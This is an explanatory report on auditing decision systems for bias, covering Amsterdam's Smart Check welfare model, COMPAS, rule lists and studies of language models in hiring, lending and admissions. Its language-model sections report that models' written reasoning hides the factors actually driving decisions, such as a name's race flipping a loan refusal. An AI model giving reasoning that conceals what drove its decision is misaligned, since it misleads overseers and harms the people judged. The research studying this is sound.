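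The measures give opposite results because 60% of non-Dutch applicants in the data were labelled as worth investigating, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants. Non-Dutch people's applications may have contained errors more often, or past investigators may have judged non-Dutch people more harshly. Both shares are far above the 7% that caseworkers flagged, so the rates in the table are a poor guide to how the model would treat ordinary applicants.

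Amsterdam chose another measure, the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. This was 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch applicants. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and thought false discovery rates measured efficiency more than harm.

Equalizing the groups on this measure would still have left a gap in false positive rates. If the model had wrongly flagged 137 non-Dutch applicants per 1,000, the same as for Dutch applicants, the false positive rate would have been 34% (137 / 403) for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants.

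The original model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before replacing them. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

#### Reweighting and the pilot

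To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that past investigators had judged 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants worth investigating. The city could balance the groups by giving each of those 40 Western cases a weight of 50/40 = 1.25 and each of those 60 non-Western cases a weight of 50/60 ≈ 0.83. The remaining 60 Western cases would each get a weight of 0.83, and the remaining 40 non-Western cases would each get 1.25. Each group would then count as 50 cases worth investigating and 50 not, so an input that only helps to tell the groups apart would no longer help the model predict the label.

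On the city's test data, this gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrongful flags. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, because removing wrongful flags of non-Dutch applicants makes the remaining flags in that group more reliable. The model also became less fair to full-time parents, whom it had already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The city had not included parenthood in its bias analysis, and Lighthouse Reports found the unfairness to parents only by testing for it.

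In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to between June and August, while the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register gives April to July. The bias had reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, without being noticeably better at finding applicants who warranted investigation.

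Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city had set the threshold too low, which is plausible given how many of the training cases were worth investigating. Raising it would have reduced the number of flags, but nobody has given a convincing explanation for the reversed bias.

Chance may have contributed to the difference. If half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 20% of them and 16.4% of the men, women would be wrongly flagged 22% more often. But the gap of 3.6 percentage points would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, so it would fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing, but conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating.

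In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to screening applications, although the city's own analysis had found that they were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

#### What reading the model contributed

Seeing the inputs helped people argue about them before the model affected anyone. The Participation Council, a committee that includes welfare recipients, persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and drop age. The council still opposed the project, partly because it thought only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead. Journalists later used the model to score an invented applicant.

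The city found the bias against non-Dutch applicants by counting errors for each group, which required the applicants' nationality and the results of investigations. The model's readable form didn't expose it. A curve can show that having more addresses raises the score, but not whether non-Dutch applicants have more addresses or whether investigators were right about them. The city also could not have learned from reading the reweighted model how it would perform on the next 1,600 applicants.

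An additive model could have helped more with the diagnosis. Anyone who has the model's curves and knows each applicant's nationality can calculate exactly how much each input contributes to the gap in average scores, as with the lender's postcode flag. The city could have done this before reweighting, after it, and again for the pilot, to see which inputs' contributions had reversed direction. It would still have needed the investigation results to learn whether the higher scores were mistaken.

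The journalists couldn't check individual cases because European data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records. Instead, the city ran the tests that Lighthouse Reports designed and returned only totals for each group. This protected privacy and gave the journalists much of what they needed for an outcome test, but they had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

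Published information about a model may not stay useful. The Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use. It still includes the city's claim that the system treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics, and it doesn't mention the reversed bias.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What investigators had | What revealed the problem | What interpretability contributed |
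| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | Scores, race and later arrests, but no formula | Error rates by race | Nothing, and secrecy left the mechanism in dispute |
| Health algorithm | Inputs, scores, training goal and patients' later health | How ill patients with equal scores were | Little, since the fault was in the goal |
| Pneumonia model (not discrimination) | Patient records and readable models | A rule that contradicted medical knowledge | It exposed the fault |
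| Rotterdam | Code, model file and training data, but no investigation results | Selection rates and altered copies of recipients | The list of inputs suggested what to test |
| Smart Check | Readable model, code and error counts by group | Error rates by nationality and gender | It helped people challenge inputs but did not expose the bias |

In all four discrimination cases, people found the bias by comparing results or running the model. This is weaker evidence against interpretability than it looks, because only Smart Check was an interpretable model, and nobody could have found bias in COMPAS, for example, by reading it.

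The cases are also a biased sample. ProPublica chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws, and Lighthouse Reports studied Rotterdam because other cities refused to give it as much information. France's social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias, so it would not have recorded any discrimination as a known problem. Outcome tests probably appear so often in these cases partly because journalists and researchers can run them without help from the system's owner.

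The published cases may also leave out successes for interpretability. If a bank's developer reads a formula, notices a suspicious postcode deduction and deletes it before launch, there is no scandal to investigate and usually no publication. The published cases therefore show how people found the bias we know about, but not how much each method missed. To measure that, researchers would need to take a random sample of systems in use and have separate teams examine each one, some teams with outcome data, some with a readable model and some with both.

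## Do a language model's reasoning and internal workings reveal its biases?

Unlike the bank's scoring formula, a language model can write out its reasoning before it decides, and researchers can study the activations it computes along the way if the developer publishes its weights. Either the reasoning or the activations might show an auditor why the model rejected a CV or a loan application. Researchers can check whether they do by changing the name on the CV and seeing whether the decision changes.

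An auditor may want to find a bias, locate what produces it, or remove it. So far, comparing a model's outputs has worked best for finding biases in decisions, while methods that work on its internals have succeeded most clearly at removing them.

### Written reasoning that never mentions race

Many language models write step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In a 2023 paper, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues questioned how far people can rely on this reasoning. The paper was an early study of reasoning that doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer.

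In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) looked for this problem in hiring. They took 111 CVs of IT workers, varied the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked models whom to interview. They tested three leading commercial models, which were OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet (2025) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025). Some tests also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024). The models with downloadable weights were Gemma 2 27B (2024), two sizes of Gemma 3 (2025) and Mistral Small 24B (2025).

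The models treated the groups almost alike when given a short prompt and an instruction not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates now showed gaps of up to 12 percentage points, always favouring Black applicants over white ones and women over men. They suspected that the diversity language from Meta's careers page was causing the gaps, but the gaps remained when they deleted it.

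The gaps were hard to predict. With Meta's details in the prompt, the three commercial models favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, and came back when the prompt also asked for the top 10%. An auditor who tested only one version of the prompt could easily have missed the gap.

Deleting names didn't solve the problem either. When CVs had no names but mentioned an alumni network, models with downloadable weights favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory. The college acted as a proxy for race, like the postcode in the bank's formula.

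The written reasoning revealed none of this bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o read it, and found no justification that mentioned race or gender. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it favoured Black and female applicants by 10 to 11 points. Changing the name changed the decision for 63 CVs, and the reasoning never mentioned the name's effect in any of these cases.

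### An automated search for unmentioned biases

Karvonen and Marks decided in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice of what to test. Their method has five steps:

1. A program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, reads these 30 applications and suggests characteristics that might affect the decision. It doesn't see any decisions.
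2. A third model rewrites each application in two versions, one that emphasises the characteristic and one that removes or reverses it. A further model checks that nothing else important has changed. This check eliminated 42% of the suggestions.
3. The model under test decides on the original applications. If its reasoning cites a characteristic in more than 30% of them, the researchers drop that characteristic, because the model uses it openly.
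4. The model decides on both versions of each application, and a statistical test shows whether the characteristic shifts its decisions.
5. For pairs in which the decision changed, another model checks whether the reasoning cites the characteristic. If it does so in more than 30% of cases, the bias doesn't count as hidden.

The fourth step uses McNemar's test, which ignores every pair in which both versions got the same decision. Suppose that b applications succeed only with the characteristic and c succeed only without it. The test calculates

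(b − c)² / (b + c)

A language model's answers vary somewhat between runs, so some decisions will flip by chance. If the characteristic makes no difference, these flips should go in both directions about equally often, and the result will exceed 3.84 in only about one in 20 tests. Arcuschin and colleagues typically tested 30 to 190 characteristics per model, so they required stronger evidence for each, equivalent to a result of roughly 10 to 13.

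In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 decided on loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The researchers report that across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. For example, if changing the religion flipped 221 decisions in favour of the minority religion and 129 against it, the gap would be (221 − 129) / 2,500 ≈ 3.7%, and McNemar's test would give 92² / 350 ≈ 24, well above the threshold for statistical significance.

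Religion appeared in the model's reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision flipped. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it refused the loan and as a minor one when it approved the loan.

In a similar pair of loan applications, a janitor stated an income of $156,564. When the application described the janitor as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income implausible for the job, raised the possibility of fraud and refused the loan. When it described the janitor as African American, the model called the income strong and approved the loan. A loan officer who read only the refusal would probably have found its reasoning convincing.

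Arcuschin and colleagues find these biases from the model's decisions alone. They use its written reasoning only to separate hidden biases from open ones, and they do not examine its internals.

### Results for seven models

They tested seven models released in 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The models decided on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The table shows the hidden biases.

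| Task | Whom the models favoured | Models with this bias | Size in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Black applicants | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religions | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | People with good English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | People who write formally | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
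| University | Women | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| University | Ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

The biases about language matter most for the argument over interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted explanations to expose faults that nobody had thought to test for. Here, a program suggested formal writing and Spanish as possible sources of bias, then tested them. This weakens the case for explanations but doesn't remove it, because the search misses any bias that o3 doesn't suggest.

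A third of the 52 hidden biases have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, which seems to contradict the claim that they are significant. This is probably because the researchers calculated the intervals with a formula for two unrelated groups of applications. McNemar's test compares the two versions of each application, so it can detect smaller differences.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested how many biases the method misses by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise certain characteristics. The method caught 85% of the biases when they told the model to hide them in its reasoning, and correctly classed all of them as stated when they told the model to be open about them.

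A model can also do well on this test by mentioning race more often. Grok showed no hidden biases in university admissions, but it mentioned one race-related characteristic in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Sometimes Grok noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant, and the filter tended to count this as citing the background. An employer that wants to know whether Grok discriminates therefore needs to measure the differences in its decisions, regardless of what Grok mentions in its reasoning.

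### Attributions and hate speech

Another way to check what a language model relied on is feature attribution, which scores each word by its contribution to the output. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested 16 variants of these methods on models that label online comments as toxic or not. They trained two older models for the task, BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), and prompted three newer ones, Llama 3.2 3B (2024) and Qwen3 4B and 8B (2025).

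To measure bias in a single prediction, they replaced the words that name a group and recorded how much the model's confidence changed. Suppose a model is 80% sure that a comment about a Muslim neighbour is harmless. It is 90% sure when "Christian" replaces "Muslim" and 94% sure when "Jewish" does. The unfairness of the original prediction is the difference between its confidence and the average of the other two, or 92 − 80 = 12 percentage points.

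They then checked whether the attribution for the group's name was larger in more unfair predictions. For race, the best correlation was 0.66 with BERT and 0.32 with Qwen3 4B, where 1 would be perfect. The correlations for a version of SHAP were only 0.21 and 0.02. Some attribution methods can therefore help find biased predictions, but a company that chose SHAP because it is well known would have learned almost nothing about which of Qwen3's predictions were racially biased.

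Occlusion, which hides a word and measures how much the output changes, did best with BERT. It is very close to the output test that the researchers used as their standard. Because they scored every method by its agreement with that test, no attribution method could have beaten the test itself. Attributions did better than a language model used as a judge. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3 4B which of its own 4,000 predictions relied on bias, it flagged only 86, and these were less unfair on average than the rest.

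Attribution methods worked less well for choosing the fairest of several models. Wang and colleagues used them to rank differently trained or prompted versions of each model by how much each version relied on group names, and compared these rankings with ones based on measuring unfairness directly on a few hundred examples. No attribution method consistently matched the direct measurement, which ranked the versions of the newer models perfectly. The attribution methods also often took more computation.

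Attributions were more useful in training. The researchers trained models to minimise

prediction error + α × reliance on words that name a group

where α sets how much the second part matters. In one test on race with BERT, this reduced the gap in false negative rates from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, while accuracy fell only from 79.0% to 78.0%. But when they chose the setting that should have made accuracy most equal, the gap in accuracy grew from 1.6 to 3.3 points. A developer would still have to measure the outcomes to know whether the training had helped.

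Six annotators looked at explanations of 48 predictions and rated how much each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. The correlation between their ratings and the measured unfairness was 0.43 for one kind of occlusion, −0.08 for the worst method, and only 0.12 for the method the annotators found easiest to interpret. Wang and colleagues don't report a group that judged the predictions without explanations, so we can't tell from this test whether the explanations helped.

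### Probes, directions and sparse features

Researchers often look inside a model by training a probe, a simple formula that predicts something about the input from the model's activations. A probe might use a hiring model's activations to predict whether a CV belongs to a woman. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about sex, but the model may not use that information in its decisions.

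A direction is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept. Researchers can find one by averaging the activations for women's CVs and subtracting the average for otherwise identical men's CVs. They can then steer the model by adding this direction to the activations for another CV, and see whether the decision changes. Sparse autoencoders apply the same idea in finer detail by breaking activations down into many features. Researchers can look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly, then strengthen the feature or turn it off.

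Hai and Li (2026) show in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* that probes can give misleadingly good or bad results. They probed BERT (2018), four sizes of GPT-2 (2019) and Qwen2.5 7B (2024) for gender, race, religion and age. The probes achieved a perfect AUC of 1.0 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute when every text named a group, but only 0.67 to 0.73 when 30% of the texts did.

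Simple arithmetic explains most of this drop. AUC is the chance that the probe correctly ranks two texts, one labelled with each group. If 30% of texts mention a group, the chance that neither text does is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, and the probe can only guess. Even a probe that ranks all the other pairs correctly therefore has an AUC of

0.51 + 0.49 / 2 = 0.755

Hai and Li calculate that with 300 texts, an auditor can't reliably distinguish a probe's result from chance if fewer than about 5% of the texts mention a group, so a probe may find nothing only because the auditor had too little data. The perfect scores aren't good evidence of discrimination either, because a model can't understand "she is a doctor" without representing that the doctor is a woman.

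### Biases inside models whose outputs look fair

The strongest argument for looking inside a model is that it may contain biases that its current outputs don't show. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma 3 12B (2025) 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. The model approved 27.13% of the Black applicants and 27.27% of the white ones. It approved only the white applicant in 12 pairs and only the Black applicant in 10, a difference that is not statistically significant under McNemar's test.

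They then calculated the direction that separates the Black names from the white ones. When they added 40 times this direction in the middle of the network, the model refused almost all of 32 white applicants it had previously approved. Applying the opposite change to refused Black applicants rarely got them approved. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that testing outputs alone isn't enough, because information that the model normally ignores can still change its decisions.

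The experiment shows that the information *can* matter, but an ordinary application wouldn't involve a push 40 times as large as the usual difference between the groups. For comparison, directions calculated from two sets of names of the same race had much less effect, but they were also smaller, so multiplying them by the same number gave a weaker push.

An auditor also can't tell from the direction who would lose out in practice. In Gemma 3 12B, pushing white applicants' activations towards those for Black names turned approvals into refusals, but Arcuschin and colleagues and Karvonen and Marks both found that the same model favoured Black applicants for jobs. The tasks differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but an auditor who relied on the direction might have expected bias against the wrong group. In Qwen2.5 14B (2024), steering had the opposite effect, and in Llama 3.1 8B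 (2024) it didn't reliably change decisions.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a hidden bias in how models judge people's expertise. They studied Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2, all from 2024. To find a direction in the models' activations that represents expertise, they subtracted the activations for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" from those for sentences by experienced people. Gemma 2 9B normally hired 78% of candidates, but it hired 53% when the researchers steered its activations away from the expertise direction.

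Next, they asked the models questions about 20 professions and added a phrase such as "I'm a woman" or "I'm low income". They report that these phrases changed the expertise score even when the answers stayed equally complex. In the hiring task, they found no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups.

The evidence is weakest for race and gender, neither of which showed significant differences, according to the caption to the main results. Gemma 2 9B also gave relatively high expertise scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users, contrary to the usual stereotype. In Llama, rejected job candidates often scored higher for expertise than accepted ones, so a higher score didn't mean better treatment.

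Neither study found a biased decision in ordinary use that an output test had missed. Both give auditors a reason to test more widely, and Karvonen and Marks show that a better output test can expose hidden bias, since their models looked fair until the prompts became realistic.

### Locating a bias with sparse features

Comparing outputs can show that a name changes the decision, but not which part of the network is responsible or what else the model associates with the name. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, looked for such associations in Gemma 2 2B and 9B (2024). They ran hospital discharge notes through the models and searched for the sparse features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race.

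In both models, the best feature was active on phrases such as "African American" and on some conditions that are more common among Black patients. It was also active on words about cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison. These associations led the researchers to turn the feature up and ask the models whether a patient was likely to become belligerent. The share of patients for whom the model answered yes rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Turning up a feature for white patients had little effect. None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason.

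The feature was useful because it suggested a harm that an auditor might not have thought to test for. The size of the effect is less meaningful, because Ahsan and Wallace chose how far to turn the feature up partly by how often the model then answered yes. The figures therefore don't show how the model treats real Black patients.

Sparse features can also miss information that a direction captures. Tripathy and Buckmann applied sparse autoencoders to Gemma 3 12B and found no features related to race, even though their direction could reverse the model's decisions. They suggest that the model spreads the information over many features, or that their autoencoders were too small. An auditor who relied on sparse features could have wrongly concluded that the model didn't represent race.

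### Removing a bias

Once a test has found a bias, the simplest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, from a brief legal reminder to a detailed set of principles. The gaps of up to 12 points appeared despite these instructions, so they edited the activations of the four models with downloadable weights.

They first calculated directions for race and gender from short invented scenarios rather than the CVs. If v is the model's activation at some point in the text, and u is the direction scaled to length 1, then v · u measures how far the activation lies towards one group. The edit replaces v with

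v − (v · u − b) × u

where b is halfway between the two groups' averages. For example, if v · u averages 6 for white applicants and 2 for Black applicants, b is 4. An applicant who scores 7 and another who scores 1 both end up with 4, and the rest of the activation stays the same. Karvonen and Marks made this edit in every layer, for every word or part of a word.

The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was the applicant's college, although the scenarios contained no information about colleges.

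The edit reduced some models' general ability. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, scores fell by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In settings without bias, the average share of applicants a model accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

Ahsan and Wallace had much less success with sparse features. In an easy task, they asked a model to invent patients with a history of cocaine abuse, and 88% of them were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and switching off the main race feature reduced it to 46%. But in five more realistic tests, where the model had to assess patients' risks or decide whether they should get pain relief, switching off all seven to nine race features reduced the effect of race by only about a tenth in one test and a sixth in another, and did nothing in the other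 three. A simple instruction reduced the bias in four of the five, though in the test on cocaine it overcorrected.

The results may differ because Karvonen and Marks neutralised a whole direction throughout the network, while Ahsan and Wallace switched off a few features in one layer. But switching off features in five layers didn't help either, and the two teams used different models and tasks. Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in realistic notes, race is mixed up with medical concepts, so removing more of it could also remove information that doctors need.

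Developers can edit a model's activations without understanding why it favours one group. Karvonen and Marks needed only examples labelled by race and gender, and they swapped names and compared interview rates again to confirm that the edit worked. An employer that rents a commercial model usually can't make such an edit, because it has no access to the activations. It can still run the same comparison and ask the developer to fix any bias it finds.

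## Can interpretable models match the accuracy of black boxes?

Auditors would have less need to explain, probe or edit black boxes if organisations could replace them with readable models that predicted just as well. But if readable models predict worse, a bank that has to use one will refuse more people who would have repaid and lend to more people who won't.

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. The claim applies mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for income and past defaults. Rudin argues that when analysts have prepared such data well, complex methods such as neural networks and boosted trees often don't perform significantly better than simple ones such as logistic regression and rule lists. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes decisions might need a black box, but had not come across any that did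 in years of work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

Rudin also suspects that published comparisons exaggerate the benefits of complexity. Reviewers often reject papers that report little or no improvement, so researchers have a reason to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. Researchers who invent interpretable models, including Rudin, have the same incentive.

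### Improving a model by reading it

Most comparisons of accuracy use a fixed dataset, but in practice analysts can look at what a model has learned, correct the data and train it again. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using data that included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. By interpreting the models, the team found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models the team found were sparse.

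This is one project, and no second team tried to correct the same data with a black box and explanation software. But benchmarks can miss the benefit of correcting a model. Removing the asthma rule from the pneumonia model, for example, would probably have made it look slightly less accurate on past patients, even though the model would have been safer to use.

### A three-rule rival to COMPAS

The best-known evidence for Rudin's claim is a very short model for predicting whether defendants in Broward County will reoffend within two years. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, produced it with an algorithm called CORELS:

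1. If the defendant is male and aged 18–20, predict reoffending.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21–22 and has two or three prior offences, predict reoffending.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict reoffending.
4. Otherwise, predict no reoffending.

Rudin prints the second age band as 21–23, but the lists in the accuracy test used 21–22.

CORELS begins with a stock of possible conditions, such as "male and aged 18–20". For this dataset there were about 122. It then looks for the list that minimises

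share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.005, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by more than half a percentage point, or about 31 mistakes among the 6,217 people in the training data. Trying every list would take too long, because 122 conditions make about 1.8 million ordered lists of three rules and 211 million lists of four.

CORELS therefore builds lists one rule at a time and discards beginnings that can't lead to a better list, a technique called branch and bound. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33.5% of people, for a total of 0.335 + 0.015 = 0.350. Another list begins with two rules that already misclassify 34.5% of people. Later rules apply only to people whom the first two didn't cover, so they can't correct those mistakes. Every list with this beginning totals at least 0.345 + 0.010 = 0.355, so CORELS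 can discard them all without evaluating them.

Other shortcuts shrink the search further. A rule that covers less than a share λ of people can't reduce error enough to offset its penalty, and when several beginnings contain the same rules in a different order, CORELS keeps only the best. When no remaining beginning could lead to a lower total than the best complete list, CORELS certifies that list as optimal. According to Rudin, this took less than a minute on the Broward data.

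The certificate guarantees that no other list made from the same conditions has a lower total on the training data, though another list might do better on new defendants, and a different kind of model might do better too. If the list is inaccurate on the training data, the certificate rules out a poor search as the reason. Ordinary decision-tree methods choose one split at a time without checking all the alternatives, so when a tree is inaccurate, nobody can tell whether short trees are inadequate or the search was poor.

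Angelino and colleagues tested the method on 6,907 defendants by training on nine-tenths of the records and testing on the rest, ten times. The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS when scores of 5 or more counted as predictions of reoffending. Random forests and seven other methods did not differ significantly from either. Even a list that used only age and prior offences was about as accurate as COMPAS.

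None of these methods predicts reoffending very well. Since 46% of the defendants reoffended, predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 54% of the time. The comparison also favours CORELS, which was trained on defendants from the same county, whereas experts designed COMPAS for use in many places. Reducing the ten-point score to a yes or no also discards some of the information judges get from COMPAS.

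*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) addressed the last problem by training models that give probabilities. The models used data from Broward County and Kentucky to predict six categories of crime within six months and within two years. Black boxes were not significantly better than interpretable models on any of these 12 problems, and the interpretable models generally beat COMPAS. However, models trained in one place tended to do worse in the other, so Broward's three rules may not work everywhere. Rudin is a co-author of both studies, and both concern an outcome that no method predicts well. Where richer data allow better predictions, complex models may improve accuracy more.

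### Errors on a long form

A model's accuracy in tests also assumes that its inputs are correct. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers, and Rudin points out that typing errors are likely to affect many defendants' forms. If each of 130 answers has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the share of forms with at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

For a form with three answers, it is 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%.

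The 73% overstates the harm, because one wrong answer among 130 may barely change the score. In the three-rule list, mistyping three prior offences as four can reverse the prediction. Rudin and colleagues, in their study of COMPAS, describe a California case in which someone entered far too short a criminal history into a very simple scoring system. The court released the defendant, who murdered a bystander before the trial. A short public rule list does make a result easy to check, since a defendant can see which fact is wrong and prove that it mattered.

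The calculation is also a stronger argument against long, hand-typed forms than against black boxes. A neural network with three inputs would have errors on only 3% of its forms too, and a bank that takes its data directly from electronic records avoids typing errors however many inputs it uses.

### Why a simple model might exist

Rudin's explanation for the success of simple models is that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models f in some class for which

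error of f ≤ error of the best model + θ

where θ is the loss of accuracy that the user would tolerate. If a bank's best model is wrong about 10% of borrowers and θ is one percentage point, every model that is wrong about at most 11% belongs to the set.

The larger the set, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. Imagine 100,000 possible models, of which 1% are nearly as good as the best, and suppose that 526 of the 100,000, scattered at random, are simple. The chance that none of the simple models is among the good ones is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. Semenova and colleagues calculate how many simple models would be enough to guarantee, with 99% probability, that the best simple model does nearly as well as the best model overall:

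| Share of all models that are nearly the best | Simple models needed, out of 100,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 5,156 |
| 0.5% | 1,051 |
| 1% | 526 |
| 2% | 262 |
| 5% | 104 |

They acknowledge that real simple models aren't a random sample of complex ones. Their more realistic theorem replaces the random sample with three conditions:

- The Rashomon set must be large.
- Every model in the set must have a simple model close to it. If all the simple models make similar predictions, even a large set may contain none of them.
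- The measure of error must be smooth, so that two models with similar predictions have similar errors.

Semenova and colleagues concede that most of these conditions are hard to verify for the methods and data that people use in practice. They suggest checking instead whether several very different algorithms reach similar accuracy. If they do, the Rashomon set is probably large, and it is worth looking for a simple model. A bank could therefore run the standard methods first and search for a readable formula if their accuracy is similar. The search may still be slow, and a loan officer may not be able to follow the resulting model, because "simple" in the proofs means only that a model comes from a smaller class.

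A bank therefore can't use the theory to predict how much accuracy it would lose by choosing a readable model. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, propose measuring this loss for each dataset by finding the most accurate model at each level of complexity. In one example, they predict a child's age from height and weight. The mean squared error is 2.04 with neither input and 0.25 with both. Their figures imply an error of about 0.42 for the best formula that uses height alone, so dropping weight to shorten the formula would add about 0.17 to the error.

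Rudin and colleagues, who defend interpretable models, say in their 2021 survey that making a model sparser almost always causes it to lose some accuracy, especially when it is already very small. But they deny that interpretability in general reduces accuracy, since a model can be readable without being tiny. The dispute is therefore partly about how complex a model can be before it stops being interpretable.

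### Evidence from lending

Blattner and Spiess's study of credit models is evidence against Rudin's claim, because their complex models were more accurate than the simple ones and produced less disparity between groups. A more detailed model can improve both. Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants from the listed postcodes would repay, and that the bank lends to anyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying. If the bank's model uses only the postcode, the bank refuses all 100. Suppose a more detailed model also uses rent history, and that 45 of the 50 applicants who have always paid their rent on time would repay. The bank then approves those 50, so it gains good customers and the gap in approval rates shrinks.

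But the improvement comes from the extra information, and a readable formula could include rent payments too. Blattner and Spiess didn't test an additive model with a separate curve for each of the hundreds of features in their complex models, so we can't tell from their results how much of the advantage requires a black box.

By contrast, Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on the data from a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The contest asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin's own team instead entered an additive model and won one of the prizes.

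### Benchmarks from 2026

Broader comparisons also suggest that additive models are competitive. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested a new additive model on 300 datasets against about 30 other methods, including the leading kinds of boosted trees, and the new model ranked in the top third. The paper also describes an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, in which seven additive models were competitive with five black boxes on 20 datasets.

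They then removed whole regions of the data from training and tested the model on those regions, as if a lender had to judge applicants with a combination of age and income it had never seen. On 40 datasets, their model's performance fell less than that of LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree method. This matters for lenders because their new applicants often differ from past borrowers.

Several methods may still outperform a model ranked in the top third, and the ranking doesn't show how large the gaps are. The model is also harder to read than the word "additive" suggests, because Dimitriadis and colleagues include a term for every pair of inputs. They found that a version without pairs performed worse. With 15 inputs there are 105 pairs to inspect, and with 300 there are 44,850.

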